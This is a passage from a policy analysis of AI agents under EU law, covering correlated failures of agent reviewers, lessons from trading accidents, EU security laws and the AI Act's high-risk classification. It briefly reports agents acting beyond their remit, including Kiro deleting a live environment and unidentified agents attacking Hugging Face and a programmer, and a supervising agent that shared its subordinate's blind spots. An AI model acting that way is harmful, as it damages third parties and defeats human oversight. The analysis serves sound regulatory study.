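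Independence matters even more when one agent checks another. Two agents built on the same model share the same training, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one unusual input can make all such agents fail at once, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation.

In one small example, Project Vend, a CEO agent was supposed to make another agent, Claudius, stricter. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots, unsurprisingly, since they ran on the same model.

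In forecasting experiments reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten agents together got 67.6% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for one agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra nine agents brought no measurable benefit. The correlation between agents' errors was 0.68 for agents running on the same model and 0.40 for agents running on different models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

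Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, both miss it about 7% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the 0.68 correlation was measured in forecasting and may not apply to reviewing.

Using models from several companies helps, but less than you would expect from the number of companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Its measure probably exaggerates the similarity, because two forecasters who answer 50% to everything would have identical errors without sharing any knowledge. But the paper gives plausible reasons for a real overlap, such as training on much of the same internet text. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure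 Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting companies can overstate diversity, and recommends measuring how similarly the models behave.

### What checks between steps change

Checks can improve the results of all three calculations. If a check after each step corrects nine out of ten mistakes, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from 37% to about 90%. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and corrects only half the mistakes, that chance is about 61%. For cascades, suppose each fault would otherwise cause two more. A check that stops 60% of these lowers R to 0.8, while one that stops half lowers it only to 1. If the agent has to wait for each check, the supervisor has fewer actions to undo.

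A check on messages between agents has to be able to stop errors, not just detect them. Xie and colleagues built software that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back to the sender. When they removed its ability to block messages, 3.1% of tasks ended free of the error they had planted, hardly more than the 2.2% without any protection.

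The researchers compared three settings of this software with a simpler method in which agents review their own messages:

| Method | Tasks with a usable result free of the planted error | Average time per such result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 92 seconds |
| Software blocks contradictions only | 88% | 150 seconds |
| Software also verifies uncertain claims from central agents | 91% | 180 seconds |
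| Software verifies every uncertain claim | 93% | 218 seconds |

The lightest setting produced most of the gain. The strictest took more than twice as long as self-review, which would remove part of the reason for using agents. The software also consulted a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company whose agents deal with new situations may have no such reference.

Knowing where to intervene also helps. Yu and colleagues disabled the instructions of some agents in a team, leaving the team's accuracy at 17%. Restoring the instructions of one agent, chosen with their method for tracing errors, raised accuracy to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged team. But the method relies on records of what each agent received and produced. A single company can collect these for its own agents, whereas the online shop in the earlier example could not see inside its host's agent.

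### What lawmakers can learn from these studies

Laboratory studies are most useful for showing that a type of failure can happen and for comparing ways to prevent it. They give lawmakers good reason to doubt that adding a second agent as a reviewer is enough, particularly if it runs on the same model. The newsroom trial and the Codex result also suggest that regulators should look at tests of the whole agent in realistic conditions, as well as tests of the model. Testing a whole agent is harder than testing a system that ranks job applicants, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness suit agents poorly.

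The same studies are a weak basis for predicting how much harm agents will do. Researchers planted the errors or wrote the unsafe requests, so the failure rates depend on those choices. To forecast harm from the 44.4% figure, a lawmaker would need to know how often employees make such requests and how often somebody notices the result in time. The figures also go out of date quickly. Sonnet 3.7 was already old when the journalists bankrupted it, and a legal threshold based on its performance would be of little use for agents on sale in late 2026.

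The largest gap in the evidence concerns third-party systems. In each study of cooperating agents, one research team controlled every agent, and most tasks involved answering questions or analysing data. None of the experiments connected agents from several companies to live services and measured how far a fault spread. To do that safely, researchers would need realistic copies of those services, or the consent of every company whose systems might fail.

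## What rules for automated trading and network security show

Financial markets had to deal with machine speed long before AI agents existed. Their regulators' rules apply to any firm whose software sends orders to a market, whether or not the software decides anything about a person. Two accidents in the United States show what such rules have to prevent. The second happened at a firm already subject to one of them.

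### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their staffs published their main findings on 30 September 2010, as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

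At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster into a falling market. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

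The main share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and regained almost all of it in the next few, according to *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* by Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair. The prices of 326 securities dropped by more than 60%. Some shares sold for a penny, partly because the only offers left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade. Exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades.

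The fall in the futures ended when an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders, which led to the recovery. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but members of an advisory committee also thought it had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. They warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

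People still disagree about the cause of the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports a denial by the seller, the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which pointed out that the futures price had rallied while it was selling. In 2015 US authorities also accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to fill. But the selling algorithm followed its instructions, without a breakdown or an attack, and the damage came from the way other programs reacted. The recorded incidents with AI agents do not yet include a cascade of this kind.

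### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its accident on 1 August 2012 began with a software installation mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

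In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

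Knight had warnings. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, could not block orders and fell behind when trading was heavy.

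Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too. They had intervened within minutes, but without knowing what was wrong.

Knight's trading also affected people who were not its customers. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

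### The controls that trading firms must have

Knight was already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule had applied since July 2011, except for some parts that took effect that November. It requires a broker with access to a market to have controls "reasonably designed" to block mistaken or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. According to Schapiro, the rule in effect bans brokers from giving customers "unfiltered" access to an exchange.

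The EU's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that the law treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any aspect of an order, unless the algorithm only chooses where to send the order or processes the trade afterwards. Knight's router would probably have counted, because it also decided how to split orders.

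The detailed duties are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6. It did not exist in 2012 and would not have applied to Knight's US business, but most of its controls correspond to something that went wrong there.

| Control | What RTS 6 requires | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Review of changes | A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live | Nobody noticed that one server lacked the new code |
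| Pre-trade limits | Software blocks orders with an unusual price, value or size, and excessive numbers of messages | The account's limit could not stop the router |
| Execution throttle | A strategy switches off after a set number of repeats until a designated employee turns it back on | The router repeated orders for 45 minutes |
| Real-time alerts | Alerts appear within five seconds of the event | The monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts |
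| Kill function | The firm can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

At the rate Knight was trading, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in the five seconds before an alert. Limits and throttles matter more at that speed because they act without waiting for a person. A kill function cancels unfilled orders but cannot undo completed trades. ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, nevertheless considers it essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. The AI Act requires a comparable stop button for high-risk systems.

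RTS 6 also requires the firm to test an algorithm before it starts trading, in an environment separate from the firm's live systems. The tests must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Before trading starts, the firm must also limit how many products the algorithm may trade, how large its orders and positions may be, and how many venues it may use. Every year the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months. It must record who made and approved each material change to the software, and when. The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys from others.

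The rules in RTS 6 that come closest to covering delegation between agents are those on "direct electronic access". A broker may let a client trade under the broker's trading code, but every order must pass through the broker's controls, and only the broker may change the limits. If the client gives its own customers access, the broker must still be able to tell their orders apart, although it need not know who they are. An investigator can therefore trace an order back along the chain.

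### Evidence that the controls work

Most of the evidence comes from single cases. The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the best example of a control that seems to have worked, but no one can know what would have happened without it.

About six weeks after the crash, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for shares in the S&P 500, which automatically paused trading in a share when its price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later extended these to more shares and some exchange-traded funds. The SEC also approved rules to abolish stub quotes and to settle in advance which mistaken trades exchanges may cancel. For the trades of 6 May, exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold for cancellation only after the event. Because these reforms came so close together, it is hard to say how much each has contributed to later stability.

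Knight is evidence that a good rule can fail if firms only appear to follow it. Its compliance department checked the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. But it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself went wrong. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting mistake he did not notice.

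Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones.

The SEC believes that a second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. The explanation is convincing, even in hindsight, and such a check takes little effort. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, which is what the fault cost the firm in little more than a minute. The loss itself gave Knight a much stronger reason to have good controls than the fine did. An agent's user has less reason to be careful when someone else bears the loss.

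In February 2026, eight years after RTS 6 started to apply, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing because European national authorities were supervising pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing differently. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a page by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the briefing is not binding. It adds that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, yet ESMA expects firms to consider in their annual self-assessments how AI affects their algorithms. An agent that trades shares therefore already has to meet these rules, even if it isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

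### How far the comparison holds for agents

Regulating trading has several advantages that are mostly missing for agents on the open internet, and the first is that the responsible party can be identified. An investment firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for every order it sends. Neither Hugging Face nor the programmer Scott Shambaugh knew at the time whose agents were attacking them.

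Trades in financial markets were once hard to trace too. SEC Chair Mary Schapiro told the Senate in 2010 that investigators had to trace trades back through several layers of intermediaries, checking each layer by hand before they could request data on the next. The SEC was then proposing a single audit trail for all markets. Building a similar audit trail for agents would be a large project, but the difficulty of tracing them today doesn't prove that it can't be done.

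An exchange can also stop everyone who trades on it. In the EU, a companion standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to have arrangements for managing volatility, suspending access and cancelling transactions. The internet has no central point where everyone can be stopped. Even the US stock market was spread across 13 exchanges and more than 200 brokers and other venues in 2010, so the new circuit breakers had to be uniform across exchanges.

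Partial equivalents exist for agents. A registry such as RubyGems can close sign-ups, though this also keeps out genuine users. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can cut off a customer's agent, much as a broker can cut off a client. But if somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no model provider that can cut off the agent.

Cancelling an agent's actions is even harder. An exchange can reverse a trade's payment and transfer of shares if it acts soon enough. Someone can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but no one can undo the disclosure of a password or a blog post to people who have already read it.

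The comparison is most useful for harm that comes from volume. A daily limit on posts, set by either the German wiki or OpenAI, would have stopped nearly all of the messages that OpenAI's agents left there. The flood of packages at RubyGems is a similar case. But Amazon's Kiro reportedly interrupted a service by deleting a single environment, and no limit on the number of actions would have prevented that. Software can compare the price and size of a share order with a threshold, but a command to delete something has no obvious equivalent, so a firm would have to decide in advance which kinds of command are dangerous.

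Testing doesn't transfer easily to agents either. A trading algorithm performs a narrow task with a known set of possible orders, but an agent accepts instructions in ordinary language and may combine its tools in ways nobody has tried. A test for "unintended" behaviour can therefore cover only a small part of what an agent might do. Firms can still copy the practice of starting with strict limits on what the agent may access and loosening them as it proves reliable.

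### What three EU security laws require of an agent

Outside finance, the EU's main rules for connected systems cover security and resilience. Nannini and colleagues list several that can apply to an agent, three of which matter most for damage to other systems.

NIS2, a directive on network security, applies to organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. They must manage the security risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and report serious incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an electricity company whose agent monitors its industrial control systems and repairs faults by itself. The electricity company has these duties, but it will probably pass some on to the agent's maker by contract. The agent could also be high-risk under the AI Act's entry on critical infrastructure.

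The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of their computer systems, test how well those systems withstand disruption, report incidents and control the risks from technology suppliers. A company that sells a bank an agent for trading or handling insurance claims may count as such a supplier. The EU's financial supervisors can also designate the most important suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They published the first list of critical suppliers in November 2025.

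These supplier rules assume that the bank knows who its suppliers are. If the bank's agent finds another company's agent online and gives it part of a task, the bank may have acquired a supplier without a contract or any check on its reliability. The simplest way to comply would be to let the agent work only with services the bank has already approved, but this would remove some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

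The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", including software sold on its own if its use involves a connection to a device or network. Manufacturers must design these products securely and deal with weaknesses discovered later. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, and the full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting those of the AI Act.

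The Cyber Resilience Act may treat two agents that do the same work differently. Nannini and colleagues write that a coding agent sold as a program to install is a product with digital elements, but that one offered purely as a web service may fall outside the law. The shop's agent in the earlier example could therefore fall outside the Act only because its maker runs it on its own servers.

Technical standards will not help much at first. European bodies are preparing 41 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, but none is specifically for AI agents. The group working on browsers agreed to leave out those with agent functions. Most of the general standards are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before the full requirements apply. They cover familiar problems such as weak access controls, but not prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text that it reads.

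### A gap between security and safety

Nannini and colleagues argue that these laws leave a gap. Security law protects a system from people who try to break into, manipulate or disrupt it, while safety law protects people from harm that a product causes. The Cyber Resilience Act can require an agent to resist attackers, but not to avoid harming people in normal operation or through foreseeable misuse. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers such harm, but probably only for physical products and the software in them. They conclude that if an agent is neither high-risk under the AI Act nor part of a physical product, no EU law requires its maker to ensure in advance that it is safe.

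In the Kiro outage, nobody broke in, and Kiro used permissions that an engineer already had. A security check that tests only whether an action was authorised would therefore have allowed the deletion. A survey that Nannini and colleagues cite finds that current defences do not prevent agents from doing damage within their permissions.

RTS 6 narrows this gap by requiring trading firms to make sure in advance that their algorithms do not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, whether or not anybody attacks them. The rule would have been relevant to the algorithm that set off the flash crash, which had no fault that a security check would have found. RTS 6 shows that the EU can write such a duty for software, but the rule covers only one industry and is mainly meant to protect markets.

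NIS2 and DORA also cover incidents that aren't attacks, because both aim to keep services running. If a bank's agent shuts down the bank's payment system by mistake, DORA's rules on managing risks and reporting incidents can apply. But both laws mainly protect an organisation's own services and the customers who rely on them. They give much less protection to the owner of an unrelated website that the bank's agent overloads.

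The Cyber Resilience Act contains a partial exception to the claim. Its first annex requires products, where relevant, to minimise their negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. A coding agent that floods a package registry could breach this requirement even if nobody has tampered with it. But because the requirement covers only availability, it would not obviously apply to an agent that leaves a service running but corrupts its data or sends money to the wrong account. It also applies only to products on the market, which excludes agents that a developer is still testing internally.

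With these corrections, the claim holds for many ordinary business agents. In the online shop example, NIS2 covers cloud providers, so it would probably apply to the hosting company and require it to protect its service against overload. The shop is unlikely to come under NIS2 or DORA, and its agent may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because it is a web service. Security law would then require precautions from the host, which received the request for extra capacity, but not from the shop, whose agent sent it.

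## When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act could cover some of what security law does not, but its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. To determine whether an agent is high-risk, its provider identifies the agent's intended purpose, compares it with the uses in Annex III and the rules for regulated products, and checks whether an exception applies.

The most detailed guide to this process is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.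 But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need good written reasons.

### Intended purpose

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and similar documents, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider has to classify the system before selling it or putting it into service.

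An agent's mistakes don't change its purpose. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, once offered somebody a job as a security guard. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but nobody intended Claudius to recruit people, so the offer would not have made it a high-risk system.

Human supervision doesn't change an agent's purpose either. The European Commission writes that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved. An agent that ranks job applicants and waits for a recruiter's approval is therefore in the same class as one that sends out the rejections itself. Nor does an agent become high-risk because it works without approvals, even though this allows it to act at machine speed.

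The applicant-ranking tool has an obvious purpose, but many companies sell agents for almost any task. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses should count as part of its intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system would then be high-risk.

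Suppose a company advertises an agent that "handles any office task". The agent can read CVs, and nothing in the company's material rules out recruitment, so it would count as high-risk. If the company forbade recruitment in its terms of service but showed the agent sorting applicants in its advertising, the agent would still be high-risk. To avoid that classification, the company would have to exclude recruitment clearly and concretely in all its material.

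A provider could challenge this rule in court. The Act defines the intended purpose as what the provider has specified, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A provider that doesn't mention hiring has arguably not specified it. The Commission could reply that the definition includes sales material, so a company that advertises an agent for any task has specified every task. This reply is convincing for sweeping advertisements but weaker when a provider describes its agent's abilities in measured terms and doesn't mention hiring.

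The rule may also have less effect than it appears to, because a provider can avoid high-risk status by writing careful exclusions. The draft does not require the provider to block the excluded uses technically, and a customer who uses the agent to screen applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties.

A provider also only has to exclude the uses that the Act lists, which do not include deleting databases or paying invoices. One odd result is that a general office agent without exclusions would be high-risk even for a customer who uses it only to deploy code, while a specialised coding agent with the same permissions would not be.

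### The listed uses and the exception for minor tasks

Annex III is an exhaustive list, so an agent whose purpose is not on it cannot be high-risk under the Annex, however much damage the agent might do. Several entries also apply only to the evaluation of natural persons. For example, the European Commission explains that a system that judges whether companies can repay their loans is not high-risk unless it is intended to evaluate individuals' personal finances.

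A system whose purpose is on the list can still escape through Article 6(3). The exception is for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and a provider can use it if the system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a text;
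- it detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

The Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement, which goes beyond a procedural task. A system that recommends how to decide a particular case does more than prepare for the decision.

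In recruitment, the exception would cover an agent that schedules interviews but not one that produces a shortlist. It would also cover an agent that checks whether an applicant is a member of the bar, because that agent only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

The provider decides whether the exception applies. It has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can review the decision and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

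A system on the list never qualifies for the exception if it profiles people, but profiling does not by itself put a system on the list. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody, for instance their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour.

Three of the four conditions describe help with work that a person has done or will do, so they suit software that supports an official or a recruiter. An agent that carries out a whole task, including the judgement it requires, will rarely meet any of them.

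### Linked agents with one purpose

A provider might try to avoid high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose it builds one agent that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares the facts with the job description, and a third that drafts invitations for the best matches. It might then argue that extracting facts is preparatory and that drafting invitations is procedural.

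The European Commission rejects this approach. When several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, it treats them as a single system, and the separate parts cannot use the exception. The Commission explicitly includes agents that interact "through linked actions", as long as together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. All three recruitment agents would therefore be high-risk. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls the clarification "a particularly helpful signal" given the spread of agents.

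The draft is less clear about minor parts of such a system. One paragraph allows the exception for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision. An interview scheduler could meet that test. But another paragraph denies the exception to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would make the scheduler high-risk just because it works alongside other agents. That paragraph also cites a passage about natural persons instead of the one about linked agents, so it may be badly drafted. A narrower reading of that paragraph makes more sense, but the Commission should settle the question in the final version.

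The single-system rule prevents evasion but does little about cascading failures, because it depends on a shared high-risk purpose, which the agents in a cascade may not have. When the online shop's agent requested more capacity from its host's agent, neither was serving a listed use. Their interaction created a new risk for the pharmacy's patients, but agents that serve no listed use don't count as high-risk just because they work together.

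### Four agents compared

The table shows how these rules apply to four agents, assuming that each provider markets its agent only for the stated job and excludes every other listed use.

| Agent's job | Closest entry in Annex III | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs | Recruitment | Yes | Limiting the agent to a minor task, such as scheduling interviews |
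| Issuing refunds for a shop | None | No | Using it to decide on public benefits or to score people's credit |
| Managing systems at an energy utility | Electricity supply | Only if it is a safety component and the utility is a designated critical entity | Adding or removing a protective function |
| Deploying code to live servers | Critical digital infrastructure, but only for safety components | Almost always no | A new entry in Annex III |

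The CV-screening agent is the easiest to classify, because one of the European Commission's examples is a tool that scores candidates and suggests a "top 5" to recruiters. The tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input for the decision, even though recruiters are free to overrule it. An agent with the same abilities is not high-risk if it ranks vacancies for a job seeker or rewrites their CV to suit a vacancy, because the employer has no control over it.

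The refund agent is not high-risk, even though it makes decisions about individuals and refusing a refund may cost a customer hundreds of euros. Annex III's entries on essential services cover only public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. If the agent also scores customers for their likelihood of fraud, it is probably profiling them, but profiling matters only for systems listed in Annex III.

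The refund agent isn't high-risk under product safety law either. It is not normally part of a regulated product, and the European Commission gives billing controls and the optimisation of claims processing as examples of functions unrelated to safety. The Commission also excludes "purely financial loss" from the dangers that can make a system a safety component, so the agent would not be high-risk even if it wrongly paid out a company's entire cash reserve.

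Whether the energy utility's agent is high-risk depends on which systems it manages. If it watches for abnormal behaviour in the grid and triggers a safe stop, it is likely to be a safety component. If it only forecasts demand or looks for hackers, it is not. An agent that combines the protective job with others would probably still be high-risk, because the 2026 amendments exclude only systems used "solely" for non-safety purposes.

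It also matters whether the agent acts or only advises. The European Commission excludes from the high-risk category a system that warns the control centre of a likely outage, partly because the system does not act by itself and an operator decides whether to switch loads. An agent that switched the loads itself could not rely on that argument.

The code-deploying agent is not high-risk either, but for a different reason from the refund agent. It may well work in a listed sector, because cloud computing and data centres are on the Commission's list of critical digital infrastructure, but it has no protective function. The Commission's only high-risk example in this sector is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include ones that optimise a network or predict its load, and a deployment agent is much more like these. Amazon's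 Kiro, which reportedly deleted and recreated an environment at a cloud provider, would therefore not have been high-risk.

### How narrow "safety component" is

The high-risk rules cover some decisions about individuals, but they also cover other risks. The product safety route covers AI in machines such as lifts and medical devices, where the danger is physical injury. Annex III includes systems for influencing the outcome of elections, which affect the public as a whole. Its second point, on critical infrastructure, covers systems that may never process any information about a person. Many decisions about individuals, including the refund agent's, are not listed in Annex III.

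The charge is still close to the truth for agents that act on other computer systems, because the Commission reads the entry on critical infrastructure very narrowly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald describes it as a "narrow gateway" in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). A system has to meet three conditions:

- It is intended as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents injury or physical damage.
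- Its job is to help run infrastructure in one of the sectors that the entry lists, such as electricity supply.
- The organisation using it is one that a member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

Because of the last condition, the same agent can be high-risk at a large utility and not at a small one. The provider may not know which of its customers are critical entities, since customers do not have to disclose this. The European Commission suggests that a critical entity can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules when it buys the system.

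Systems used solely for cybersecurity do not count, and neither do components that protect only against non-physical harm. An agent that corrupts a water company's billing records would not meet the requirement of physical harm, although thousands of customers might receive wrong bills. The Commission also wants providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage.

This reading doesn't fit well with the reason for the entry. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers included critical infrastructure because failures could endanger lives on a large scale and appreciably disrupt ordinary social and economic activities. An outage at a cloud provider can cause that kind of disruption without damaging any equipment. The Commission defends the reading on the ground that the Act rests on product safety law, which deals with physical harm. That explains the choice but gives little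 effect to the lawmakers' concern about economic disruption.

The draft's examples are also hard to reconcile. A tool that translates between transport staff and drivers counts as a safety component, because clear communication contributes to safety. A system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid does not, because the Commission sees no direct link between the system and potential harm, even though it acknowledges that the system's errors "can affect grid stability" and lead to supply failures. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if an operator only checks the anomalies to "enrich the decision-making process". Two providers of very similar software could therefore disagree in good faith about whether it is high-risk.

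Lawmakers changed the definition itself in July 2026, two months after the draft came out. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.

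Systems that serve only efficiency, automation or convenience are excluded as safety components, unless their failure "would endanger health and safety" (Article 6(1b)). This exception could widen the entry on infrastructure. The European Commission's draft already applies a similar test to products. For example, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. For critical infrastructure, however, only systems with a protective function count under the draft.

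The new article does not make this distinction, because it applies to the whole Act. An agent that balances electricity loads to save money could therefore be high-risk if its failure would cut the power to people who depend on medical equipment. The same argument might apply to an agent that deploys code at a cloud provider used by hospitals, but it would be harder to make, because the provider could reply that hospitals have backups and that most faulty deployments endanger nobody. The final guidelines will have to address this question, and the answer could matter more for agents than anything the Commission has written about them directly.

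### Adding new uses to the list

The Commission could bring more agents into the high-risk class without a new law. Article 7 allows it to add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a measure it adopts by itself. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Act also provides for a yearly review of Annex III.

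A new entry could, for example, cover agents that change the live systems of cloud providers, data centres or domain name services without prior approval. It would apply to agents like Kiro, and providers could tell more easily whether their agents are high-risk than if they had to rely on an argument about the meaning of "safety component".

Article 7 allows this option only if the new use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Agents at cloud providers fit the area of critical infrastructure. Agents that deploy code or handle refunds for an ordinary online shop fit none of the eight areas, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to include them.

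The condition on risk may be just as hard to meet. In the recorded incidents, people mostly lost time, money and data. According to Amazon, the Kiro outage affected a tool for tracking spending, which is unlikely to have endangered anyone's health. The Commission would have to show that similar actions elsewhere could endanger health.

Under the Act, when the Commission assesses which uses belong on the high-risk list, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily somebody can correct or reverse the outcome. But neither factor affects whether the existing list covers a particular agent.

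### A trigger based on what an agent can do

Lawmakers could go further and classify agents directly by their permissions, their autonomy and the reversibility of their actions. For example, an agent could count as high-risk if it can change live systems without approval in ways that nobody can reverse within an hour. The code-deploying agent would meet this test if it could delete data that had no backup. The utility's agent would meet it if it could cut off customers, and the refund agent would meet it because the shop cannot easily take back money it has paid out. The CV-screening agent might not meet it if it only writes scores for a recruiter, so lawmakers would need to keep Annex III and add this test to it.

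Such a trigger would also catch harmless tools. An agent that sends birthday greetings acts irreversibly, because it can't take back an email that someone has read. Imposing the high-risk duties on every agent that sends emails would be expensive and protect almost nobody.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also considering how much damage an agent can do. If a refund agent can pay out at most €1,000 a day, the shop can lose no more than that before someone checks the records the next morning. Without a limit, an agent that wrongly sends €50 to each of 10,000 customers loses €500,000. A threshold between these amounts would make only the second agent high-risk. It would also encourage firms to set limits, which the EU's rules for automated trading already require. Thresholds are much harder to set for deleted data or leaked passwords, which have no obvious price.

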